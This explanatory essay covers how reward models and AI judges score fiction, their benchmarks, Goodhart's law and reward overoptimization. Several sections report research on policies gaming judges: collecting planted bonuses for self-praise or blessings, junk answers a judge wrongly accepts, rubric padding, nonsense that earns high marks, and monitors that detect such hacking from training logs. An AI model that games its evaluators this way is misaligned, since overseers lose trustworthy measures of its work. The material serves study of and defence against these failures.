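Sales and upvotes pose a further difficulty because people can see what others have chosen. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured the effect in an online music market, often called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could download songs they had never heard of. Some could see what earlier participants had chosen, and others could not. Those who could were split among separate copies of the market, so each song had several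 independent chances to become a hit.

When participants could influence one another more strongly, the songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but "any other result was possible", according to the published abstract.

Luck alone can make one story much more popular than another that is equally good. Suppose two equally good stories start with one reader each, and each new reader chooses a story at random, with probability proportional to the number of readers it already has. In the long run, the first story's share of readers is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100%, so half the time one story finishes with at least three times as many readers as the other. A trainer who saw only those final counts would think the more popular story was much better. Real readers also use their own judgment,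 which makes the outcome less arbitrary.

Popularity can therefore help a reward model tell very good stories from very bad ones, but it is a poor guide to the many stories in between, where most of a competent model's work would fall. Luck averages out over enough stories, but the effects of an author's fame and a publisher's advertising don't, because they favour the same kinds of book every time. Low sales are also ambiguous. Gupta and colleagues cite economic research on the recent surge in self-published books, many of which have few ratings on Amazon, and note that people may dislike these books or may not be reading them.

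A story app can avoid much of this by copying the Music Lab setup in which participants saw nobody else's choices. It can send different stories to randomly chosen readers and hide how many other people finished each one. Then a story can't get ahead through early luck or a famous name. But the test leaves out the chance to talk with other people about a popular book. Gupta and colleagues worry that stories made for one reader will lose this entirely, because nobody else will have read them.

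## Reward models and AI judges of fiction

Readers can't score every story in a training run, so trainers use a language model to predict what people would choose, and those predictions become the reward. In published tests on creative writing, agreement between these predictions and people's choices ranges from below 15% to above 80%. Some of that range reflects real differences between scorers, but much of it comes from how researchers chose the texts and the labels.

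### Three designs

The simplest design is the reward model described at the start, called "scalar" because it returns one number for each story. It is fast, and a trainer can put its numbers directly into the GRPO formula. But the number comes without an explanation, so it is hard to tell what the model has learned to reward.

An LLM judge is a general language model with a prompt such as "Which of these two stories is better, A or B?" It needs no preference data, and a developer can change its criteria by rewriting the prompt. Judges are often biased towards one of the two positions, so careful testers show every pair in both orders and average the results, which gives a judge that always picks the first story a score of exactly 50%.

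A generative reward model is a cross between a standard reward model and an AI judge. Developers train it on human preferences, but it answers in words, usually by writing out its reasoning and then naming the better story.

Comparing stories in pairs takes a lot of compute in training when groups are large. A trainer can reward each story by the share of comparisons it wins. A group of four stories has six pairs, which means 12 comparisons if each pair is judged in both orders. A group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, needs 4,032, while a scalar model processes each of the 64 stories only once. Judges can also score one story at a time, as in the *POLARIS* loop.

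Researchers use the same basic test for all three designs. They hold back some examples with known human choices and count how often the scorer picks the story that people picked. With two stories to choose from, random guessing is right 50% of the time.

### Learning from Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people reply to prompts with stories. Of two stories for the same prompt, the one with more upvotes counts as better. Votes depend partly on luck and timing, as downloads did in the Music Lab experiment, and stories posted earlier have more time to collect them. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with a vote gap under 25%. The longer story had won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they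 removed more pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

The training set had 43,827 pairs of stories, all from before 2023, and the test set had 2,480 newer pairs. A scalar reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model picked the winner in 78% of the test pairs. A Llama model of the same size that was only prompted to judge picked it in 58%. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and newer judges may well do better.

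Cleaning the data mattered more than having a lot of it. Fein and colleagues also trained small reward models on less carefully cleaned collections, the largest with over a million pairs. Accuracy levelled off at 65% when they ignored posting times. It levelled off at 70% when they corrected for posting times but not length, and the resulting model usually picked the longer story.

They also broke the preferences down into interpretable features to see what voters favored. Stories did better if they showed the main character's inner thoughts, broke the fourth wall or had witty dialogue, and worse if they had a lot of world-building or vivid descriptions of pain and death. In 50 pairs that the researchers read themselves, the winner often had a twist or a clever punchline. A scorer with these preferences might work quite well for a reader who wants the comic heist. It would probably undervalue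 the novella about the father's workshop, although warm family scenes also helped a story's chances.

People wrote all of these stories, but a reward model used in training has to score machine-written ones. So Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to pick the best and worst of each set. Between 10 and 13 people compared the two stories from each set, and they agreed with the reward model's ranking 56.4% of the time.

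The 56.4% is a weak result for the widest score gap among 64 stories, but it isn't directly comparable with the 78%, because the Reddit labels combine many people's votes while the 56.4% counts individual choices. If readers split 60 to 40 on every pair, a reward model that always picked the more popular story would still match individual readers only 60% of the time. Either the reward model transfers poorly to machine-written stories, or readers didn't agree much about these stories. In both cases, smaller score differences between stories by the same model shouldn't be trusted much.

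### One story out of four

*StoryAlign* introduced a benchmark made up largely of machine-written stories. StoryRMB has 1,133 items, each with a prompt and four stories, and the scorer has to find the best one. Guessing gets 25%. The labels come from three sources:

- In 509 items, the winner is a human story from r/WritingPrompts. The researchers presumed that it was the best of the four and asked annotators to confirm this. They dropped another 91 items because the annotators were unsure.
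- In 394 items, four language models largely agreed on a ranking, and annotators checked it.
- In 230 items, the language models disagreed, and annotators ranked the stories themselves.

GPT-4o, used as a judge, was the best existing scorer, picking the winning story out of four 66.3% of the time. That is lower than Claude's 73% on LitBench, but finding one story among four is harder than choosing between two. If the three losing stories are equally strong and the scorer's picks follow the Bradley-Terry formula extended to four options, 66.3% corresponds to about 86% accuracy on pairs.

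General-purpose scalar reward models did much worse, scoring from 14.9% to 49.7%. With over a thousand items, bad luck can't explain the three scores below 25%. *StoryAlign* reports that existing reward models did markedly worse on items where the winning story was written by a human. A scorer that never picked the human story and guessed on the other items would get 13.8%, close to the lowest score in the test.

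Whether a reward model's preference for machine prose counts as an error depends on whose taste the trainer wants to match. StoryRMB's annotators were asked to confirm a winner that the researchers had already chosen. If they knew a person had written it, they may have rated it more highly for that reason, as readers did in the labelling experiments. Ordinary readers who weren't told the author have often preferred the machine's version, so a reward model that favours machine prose could be wrong by StoryRMB's standard and still agree with those readers.

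The same team then trained a reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs of stories, each with one labelled as better. About 6,000 pairs compare two human stories from the Chinese website Douban, and the better one is the one with more readers. Another 30,000 pair a human story with a copy that a language model has deliberately damaged, for instance by changing the ending so that the plot is no longer coherent, and the original is labelled better. In 10,000 more, two language models continue the same human opening, and the label favours the model that was shown the human author's continuation. For the remaining pairs, roughly half the total, either a language model chose the better story or the team counted a larger model's story as better than a smaller model's. Readers' behaviour therefore decided only about 6% of the labels. The team checked its assumptions about the damaged copies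 and the continuations on just 20 samples each.

The version of StoryReward built on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% on StoryRMB, up from 53.5% when Qwen3-8B itself was the judge. The version built on Llama scored 61.4%, up from 24.3% but still below GPT-4o. Part of the improvement may come from learning to recognise human writing. A scorer that could do only that, and guessed when all four stories came from machines, would get 58.7%.

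The first reward model in *StoryAlign* learned from pairs in which the real human continuation beat a machine's. It averaged below 30%, perhaps because it relied on superficial differences in language, so the final training data compares two machine continuations instead. Even so, the Qwen version tends to pick stories with more very short and very long sentences than the correct answers have. *StoryAlign* suggests that the model may treat this habit of human writers as a sign of quality.

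Another experiment suggests that StoryReward learned more than that. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked them. When StoryReward and another reward model each selected the best story, people ranked StoryReward's selection lower in fewer than 30% of cases. Because the same model wrote all the stories, the ability to tell human writing from machine writing couldn't have helped directly. This result is more relevant to training than the 75.0%, because a reward model used in training also has to choose among several attempts by one model.

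### Texts without obvious mistakes

A scorer can do well on many tests by noticing bad grammar, factual errors or a story that ignores the prompt. Once a policy stops making such mistakes, the ability to notice them is of little use. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench to test how well scorers judge writing without these errors. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and software removed those with serious errors. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (good enough to publish). The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, and random guessing would pick the preferred text in half of them.

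Two design details make the results harder to apply to fiction. Only some of the texts are stories, because the 51 categories also include résumés, product manuals and meeting minutes. The preferred English texts are also longer, averaging 1,450 words against 840 for the others, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790, so a few very long texts account for much of the gap.

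Scalar reward models agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, and LLM judges 53.9%. The best generative reward model reached 81.8%, the figure the paper emphasises. The table shows the agreement rates for some of the scorers.

| Scorer | Design | All English | All Chinese | English fiction | Chinese fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% | 62.9% | 55.9% |
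| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% | 49.0% | 52.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | judge | 48.1% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 65.7% | 62.7% | 65.7% | 80.2% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | judge | 68.7% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 79.7% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative | 56.8% | 50.3% | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative | 62.5% | 62.6% | 58.6% | 71.7% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative | 81.8% | 73.3% | 89.6% | 86.4% |

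The 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%, and the average for all three across both languages is 64.6%. This average is the fair comparison with the scalar models' 52.7%, and it reduces the generative models' advantage from 29 points to 12.

The averages for the other two designs also obscure large differences in accuracy. Ying and colleagues call both designs indistinguishable from chance, but several scorers got above 54%, which random guessing on 1,200 pairs would almost never achieve. The 14 judges averaged about 66% on Chinese fiction, where two reached 80%, but only 53% on English fiction.

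Two scalar models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English results in all eight genres. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, and the version dated 29 January 2026 still contains it. The scalar average rises to 54.7% without those two rows, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

Some scorers' results vary widely between genres, which Ying and colleagues emphasize, but chance may explain part of the variation. AceMath-7B, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. Nearly every result for Chinese poetry is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests there were only 11 pairs of poems. If so, 18.2% means two right out of 11, and someone guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time. With 21 scorers and eight genres in two languages, a few such results are likely even if no scorer is particularly weak at poetry.

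### Does it help to reason first?

Ying and colleagues' results cast doubt on their suggestion that a good reward model for writing may need to reason before it decides. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B and RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B are the same size and both write out their reasoning, but the first scored 25 points higher in English. Something else, such as the underlying model or the training data, must explain that difference. The judges that reason at length also did no better than the others.

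In a more controlled comparison, Fein and colleagues trained generative reward models on the same Reddit pairs, some to answer only "A" or "B" and some to write an explanation first. The letter-only models roughly matched the scalar model's 78% accuracy, while the models that wrote explanations reached 72%.

This doesn't prove that reasoning is useless for judging stories. The models were imitating explanations by GPT-4.1, which may have little to do with why people on Reddit voted as they did. Among the models that wrote explanations, the larger ones also did better than the smaller ones. Fein and colleagues found that judges' verdicts tended to be more accurate when their explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations made little difference. Explanations may still be useful because a trainer can inspect them, as long as nobody assumes that they reveal why the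 model chose as it did.

### The pairs that benchmarks leave out

All three benchmarks leave out close calls. LitBench excludes pairs with similar vote counts, and StoryRMB excludes the human stories that annotators weren't sure about. WritingPreferenceBench keeps a pair only if at least two of three annotators favour the same text and the scores differ by at least one point. This is reasonable because a test needs right answers, but it makes the test easier than the actual work of a reward model or AI judge, which includes close calls.

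A benchmark that keeps only the pairs of stories on which readers agree can leave out many of the comparisons a scorer makes in training. Suppose a policy writes 100 pairs of stories for people who have had a bad week. In 50 pairs, almost all readers prefer the same story. In 30, readers split because some want comedy and others want something sad, and in the last 20 the two stories are equally good. The benchmark keeps the first 50, and a scorer that gets 40 of them right has an accuracy of 80%. In training, the scorer gives the two stories different scores in all 100 pairs, and the policy learns from every difference, including those in the 50 pairs the benchmark left out.

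The rule in WritingPreferenceBench also allows some disagreement among annotators. If none of the three sees a tie, at least two will favour the same text, so requiring two out of three to agree mostly removes ties. The one-point gap excludes close calls. In practice, the preferred English texts average 2.9 out of 3 and the others 1.6. This is roughly the difference between a publishable piece and a formulaic or competent one, and four stories by the same well-trained model will rarely differ that much in quality.

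A pair can pass when one of the three annotators disagrees, so even a skilled human reader wouldn't score 100%. In those pairs, the annotators match the label 67% of the time on average. If many of the pairs were split this way, a scorer's 70% could be close to the best possible.

The remaining agreement comes partly from training the annotators. In the *Beyond Correctness* study, they spent eight hours learning the scoring guide and discussing their disagreements over 50 practice texts. That makes the labels more consistent, but a scorer that matches them has learned the taste of a few people who studied the same guide, including only four for English.

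A trainer can avoid much of this by building a small test from the policy's own stories, keeping the pairs that divide readers, and recording the share of readers who chose each story rather than just the winner. If 70% of readers choose the comic story over the sad one, the right gap between the two stories' scores is 0.85, as before. A gap of 3 would correspond to 95% of readers choosing the comedy, and training would push the policy towards comedy much harder than readers' choices justify. Benchmark accuracy counts both gaps as correct.

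### Learning from an editor's changes

Votes and ratings don't show what was wrong with the losing story, but edits can. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained a writing-quality reward model on expert edits, mostly to machine-written text. When a professional improves a passage, the draft and the edited version form a preference pair. If an editor deletes only "And so he learned that letting go is a kind of love" from the workshop novella, the two versions differ only in that sentence, so the pair identifies it as the fault.

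A reward model should be able to learn from edits to recognise clichés and clumsy sentences. But each edit changes only a small part of the text, so edits contain little information about whether the plot was worth writing. On StoryRMB, which compares whole stories, the writing-quality model scored 24.0%, slightly below chance.

Fein and colleagues ran their best Reddit-trained model on five test sets that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had released. On four of them, it got 47% to 54% of pairs right, which is at or near chance. One of those four is named after the study with the 14 yes-or-no questions, and the model got 68 of its 144 pairs right. On the fifth set, it got 67% right.

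A model that learned from readers' votes can barely identify which draft an editor improved, and a model that learned from editors can't pick the best of four stories. Neither model's score on its own kind of test reveals that it lacks the other ability. A trainer could use the first model to choose between stories and the second to choose between revisions of the same story. Using either as a general measure of writing quality would be riskier.

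### High marks for nonsense

In 2023, AI judges were almost useless at answering the 14 questions about short stories, but they have clearly improved since then. The most optimistic recent claim is in *SAGE* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), where a language model scores stories on cultural, emotional and philosophical dimensions over several rounds of reflection. Wang and Zhou tested it on 50 canonical stories, 30 pulp stories and 20 stories by language models, and claim that this kind of evaluation can achieve "measurement-grade reliability".

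A reliable judge can still be wrong, like the evaluators who counted exclamation marks. The three groups of stories are easy to tell apart, and a language model was probably trained on many of the canonical stories and on criticism that praises them. Scores on the separate dimensions correlated at 0.65 to 0.68, so a large part of each score may reflect a single overall impression. A harder test would use unpublished stories of similar quality and compare the scores with readers' choices.

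Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether fiction has to be well written to get high marks from AI models. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding film-noir atmosphere, technical jargon and words for body parts. OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, rated each version's literary quality out of 10, and he repeated the tests many times.

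The models consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even with reasoning switched on. One of the most extreme versions, which got a high mark, began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could change GPT's evaluation of it, for better or worse. His work had not been peer reviewed as of March 2026.

The original sentences are very flat, so it isn't surprising that a judge prefers some decoration, but the marks stayed high even after the meaning had gone. The judges apparently responded to words that often appear in ambitious prose, regardless of whether they made sense together. The guide for annotators in *Beyond Correctness*, however, treats "quantum" in a non-scientific text as a sign of flawed writing. A judge that favors such words would lose points on that benchmark, which may be one reason OpenAI's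 o3 did worse than chance on the Chinese pairs.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved, told AFP that the effect can short-circuit a model's judgment, but that it wasn't clear to him that humans are very different. Many people have praised poems they didn't understand, and human judges have their own blind spots. Giving Heilig's sentences to a few hundred readers would show how much their judgments differ from a model's.

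Even if people were as easy to impress as AI judges, a trainer would still have a problem, because a reader having a bad week wants a story she can follow. Shevlin warned that processes with little human oversight could be open to exploitation, and one such process is an AI judge scoring every story in a training run without a person reading along.

Trainers can use Heilig's method to test a judge inexpensively. They can take a story that readers like, replace a few sentences with impressive-sounding nonsense, and see whether the judge's score goes up. They should write new nonsense for each test. After Heilig published an earlier experiment in August 2025, GPT began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which made him suspect that OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them. If he is right, a judge could pass his original test and still give higher scores to new nonsense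 of the same kind.

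## What happens when a model is trained hard against a story score

A judge that gives high marks to nonsense does little harm as long as the stories it scores make sense. Suppose one story in 10,000 contains a passage that the judge badly overrates. A benchmark of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of containing no such story, so the judge's accuracy on it will almost certainly not reveal the flaw. But if a trainer has the policy write 10,000 stories for a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest, there is a 63% chance that at least one story is overrated, in which case the trainer will keep an overrated story.

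Reinforcement learning has the same effect. Suppose the overrated stories score five points higher than the rest, which all score the same. Under the exact solution with the KL penalty, the overrated stories' share of the policy's output rises from 0.01% to 1.5% at β = 1, 69% at β = 0.5, and practically 100% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the policy almost never writes ordinary stories, which the judge still scores as accurately as before.

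### Four ways for a score to fail

Goodhart's law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart happens because a score never matches its target perfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. For stories, suppose the score is the story's quality plus an unrelated error, such as the rater's mood, and that both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This score would pick the better of two random stories 75% of the time, which is close to what good reward models achieve on fiction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

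expected quality = score × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

Here, a story's quality is on average half its score. The best-scoring of 1,000 stories would score about 4.6 on average, and its quality would be about 2.3. Choosing from more stories still gives better ones, and more ratings per story would shrink the error in the score.

Extremal Goodhart is worse, because more optimization can make the stories worse. It happens when the policy moves outside the range in which the score and the target were correlated. Among stories with up to three striking images a page, those with more images may well be better. A reward model that learns this from human stories was trained on no pages with thirty, and may give such a page the highest score. The only sure way to find out whether the new stories are better is to show them to readers.

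In causal Goodhart, a feature is correlated with quality, but adding it doesn't make the story better. The hopeful last line was one example, and the names of tools in the novella about the father's workshop might be another. Writers who know what a spokeshave is for have often spent time in workshops and noticed how people behave there. A policy can add the word "spokeshave" without any of that experience. A trainer can test for this by adding tool names to a random half of a set of stories and asking readers which they prefer.

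In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure on purpose. A novelist who discovers that a language model is judging a contest could write a scene in which a famous critic reads the hero's manuscript, which is also the text of the novel, and declares it a masterpiece. A writer who understands the judge can plan this scene in advance, whereas reinforcement could produce it only if the policy happened to write something like it first. Gao and colleagues didn't expect to see this in their experiments because their models weren't capable enough, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that were. Their models belonged to the GPT-3 family, which limits what the results imply about current models.

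### How far is too far

Gao and colleagues measured how quickly a score stops being useful. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

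They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-n selection, the method behind Chai's chatbot, and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: true reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement: true reward = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes how much the early optimization helps, and b describes how fast the benefit shrinks. The table shows the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.1. The proxy column assumes that the proxy score rises in step with d, which is roughly what happened.

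| d | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 5. By d = 10, the chosen responses are no better than ones picked at random, but the proxy score is twice its value at d = 5, so someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

These coefficients simplify the arithmetic but overstate how well the proxy holds up under optimization. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 1 takes about six stories per prompt, d = 3 takes about 22,000, and d = 5 takes around 200 billion. With b = 0.2, the peak moves to d = 2.5, or about 1,400 stories. A trainer who uses a decent reward model to pick the best of 16 stories has therefore probably not reached the peak. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and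 its prediction held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement can move a policy much further than selection. It also uses more KL divergence for the same improvement, so the two curves need different coefficients. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the reinforcement curve peaks at a true reward of 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they remained reliable under more optimization. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. The screenwriters' roughly 4,000 pairs exceed that threshold, but a tenth of them would fall well below it. The threshold could be different for newer models, which have learned more about fiction before being trained on any comparisons.

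The KL penalty helped less than its popularity suggests. At any distance from the original policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. Collecting new labels during training looks more promising. If the trainer builds a new reward model k times and the coefficients stay the same, the formula predicts an extra b·d·log k. In the reinforcement example, four rounds would raise the true reward at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to about 3.2. This calculation relies on simplifying assumptions, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

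"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that extremal Goodhart explains most of the decline in the true reward, since regressional Goodhart alone would leave it rising. In the experiment, the gold model is right by definition, whereas readers' choices after one quick reading may differ from what a trainer wants a story to do. The experiment leaves out this gap, which matters a great deal for stories, so a real run could pass its peak earlier than the curves suggest.

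### What later work has added

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's choices used in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't stop over-optimization and may have made it worse, so removing the most obvious bias from a story score may not be enough to fix it.

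Whether the true reward levels off or falls depends on how large the score's rare errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* by studying the tail of the error distribution. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimization is useless and "strong" when it does harm, and harm is more likely when the tail is long. The overrated story at the start of this section is a small example of a long tail. A score that can't overrate any story by much, for instance because each criterion is worth at most one point, should be safer in this respect.

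Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

In their mathematical model, the quality of each response is an independent random draw, and comparisons give information only about the responses being compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the most anyone can do is find the best of those, and the best of 2M random draws improves very slowly as M grows. K should therefore be about as large as log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks optimizing for errors.

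They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted the peak reward closely, and the trend held even when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in several of the tests, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact form of the rule.

For a trainer with 4,000 pairs of stories, log M is about 8.3. With 300,000 pairs it is 12.6. If the best improvement were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, 75 times as much data would raise it by only 23%. That figure may not hold in practice, because real reward models generalize from one story to another, which the mathematical model rules out. Aouad and colleagues also used prompts about code, mathematics and other topics, had no human raters, and selected or reweighted existing responses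 instead of using reinforcement learning.

### Planting a flaw in the judge

Rubrics don't remove the problem, because a judge still has to apply them. A real judge has many biases, and it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a known bias. One language model scored each response against a rubric, and a second check added half a point if the response had an irrelevant feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a fixed layout. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the total score. They ran the training separately for each of the four features on each of two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health.

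In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus, and the total score kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The policy never learned to add blessings in the instruction runs or to use the fixed layout in the health runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced these features too rarely in those settings for training to reinforce them.

On the health questions, blessings took off at step 68, but self-praise didn't until step 460. Early in training, good responses were about as likely as bad ones to contain a blessing, but the odds of self-praise were only 0.57 times as high in good responses as in bad ones. Ordinary training probably suppressed self-praise at first, which delayed its discovery. In the instruction runs, too, features associated with good responses took off sooner. If stories behave similarly, the first habits to become excessive will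 be ones that good stories share, such as vivid description, and a person checking for absurdities will miss them.

The damage varied with the bonus. The original model scored 4.5 on WritingBench, a general test of writing. After health training without a planted bias it scored 4.1, so the bonus did not cause all of the loss. Adding a bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 3.3, while adding one for blessings or favoured words lowered it only to 4.0. Neither dataset was about fiction.

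Wang and colleagues also tried to detect the problem from training logs. Monitors that checked one step at a time missed three of the six cases. An AI agent that compared early and late responses found all six, and its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Someone training a model on fiction could make the same comparison by hand, reading a dozen stories from step 50 alongside a dozen from step 450. Each of the later stories may seem fine until the reader notices that they all share a habit the early ones lack.

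### Passing the rubric with a worse answer

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse writing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated bad judging from bad rubrics. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three leading language models check the results.

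Much of the apparent progress with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, was false. Among the medical criteria that this judge newly marked as met, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge's typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement and giving credit for something the response only implied.

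But even with the strong judge, the medical model's overall quality got worse when judged without the rubric. The three checkers preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

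The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain. Listing these is much easier than listing every way to be tedious or misleading, and this is also true for fiction. A rubric for the comic heist story might ask for a clever plan, a setback, a distinctive voice for each thief and a surprise at the end. A policy can satisfy all four criteria and add six more setbacks, and the rubric has no penalty for making the story exhausting. Trainers have already seen padding in experiments with writing.

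 Mahmoud and colleagues studied no fiction, so how badly a story rubric would fail in this way remains to be measured.

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes one countermeasure, "rubric dropout", which removes a random selection of criteria at every training step so that no two steps use the same rubric. The paper's own method looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. Neither method can add a criterion that nobody has thought of.

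### Which flaw comes first

Every judge has many flaws, and a trainer would like to know which to fix first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found a way to predict this for mathematics. Their judges compared a model's answer with the correct one, but sometimes accepted junk such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Training can reinforce such a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiplied the two rates and called the result "exposure":

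exposure = responses per step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and is accepted by the judge 30% of the time produces about three rewards per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that appears in only 0.3% of responses, produces about 0.7 rewards per step. The second pattern is better at fooling the judge but is rewarded less often because it is so rare.

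Lyu and colleagues carried out 36 main training runs with seven judges, and the policy exploited a flaw in 12 of them. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only success in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. When the researchers blocked the pattern that had taken over a run, another took over within 20 steps of when the original had. Exposure predicts only the first pattern exploited. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more readily later replaced it.

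The evidence comes from one small model (1.5 billion parameters) and problems with whole-number answers. The model almost never wrote the junk patterns on its own, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its earlier training data. Without this step, no exploitation occurred.

Applying the result to prose habits is a hypothesis that these experiments did not test. It is interesting because a model has many prose habits before any reinforcement. Suppose a policy ends 30% of its stories with a line of gentle wisdom, and the judge overrates one in five of those endings. That gives about 15 undeserved rewards in 256 stories. If the policy also writes impressive nonsense once in 100,000 stories, and the judge nearly always overrates it, the same 256 stories would yield about 0.002 undeserved rewards for nonsense. On these invented figures, training would exaggerate the endings long before it reinforced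 the nonsense.

A story judge gives a score instead of just accepting or rejecting, so a trainer would have to replace the false-positive rate with another measure, such as how far adding a habit raises the judge's score above what readers think the story deserves. The trainer could measure that for ten habits, multiply each result by how often the policy shows that habit, write down the predicted order, and then see which habit grows first.

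### "Eyeball kicks"

Some critics think they already see the effect of this kind of training in published fiction by language models. In the post "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", the blogger nostalgebraist examined stories by R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in May 2026 that nostalgebraist had complained that R1 crammed its stories with "eyeball kicks", a term borrowed from Ginsberg for flashy phrases that grab the reader's attention.

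Alexander's examples also include an OpenAI model built for fiction. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced it in March 2025 and shared one of its stories, but OpenAI never released it. In the two models' examples, a jar of laughter shatters and the laughter pools on the floorboards, a woman's shadow unspools from her feet, and absence and latency are "like characters who drink tea in empty kitchens". Many of these phrases join something abstract to something people can touch. Alexander also quotes another critic, Coagulopath, who thought R1 was choosing from 20 or 30 stock images, such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats.

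Alexander thinks both models probably learned from the ratings of people with little training in judging fiction. A model with limited ability, trained to get high ratings from them, learns a few easy tricks. One is to use phrases like these, which sound literary for half a second, before the reader notices that they mean little. A simple recipe can produce any number of them. He concedes that some of R1's phrases do make sense and become grating only when one appears every three sentences. If he is right, the models' reliance on such phrases is an example of extremal Goodhart.

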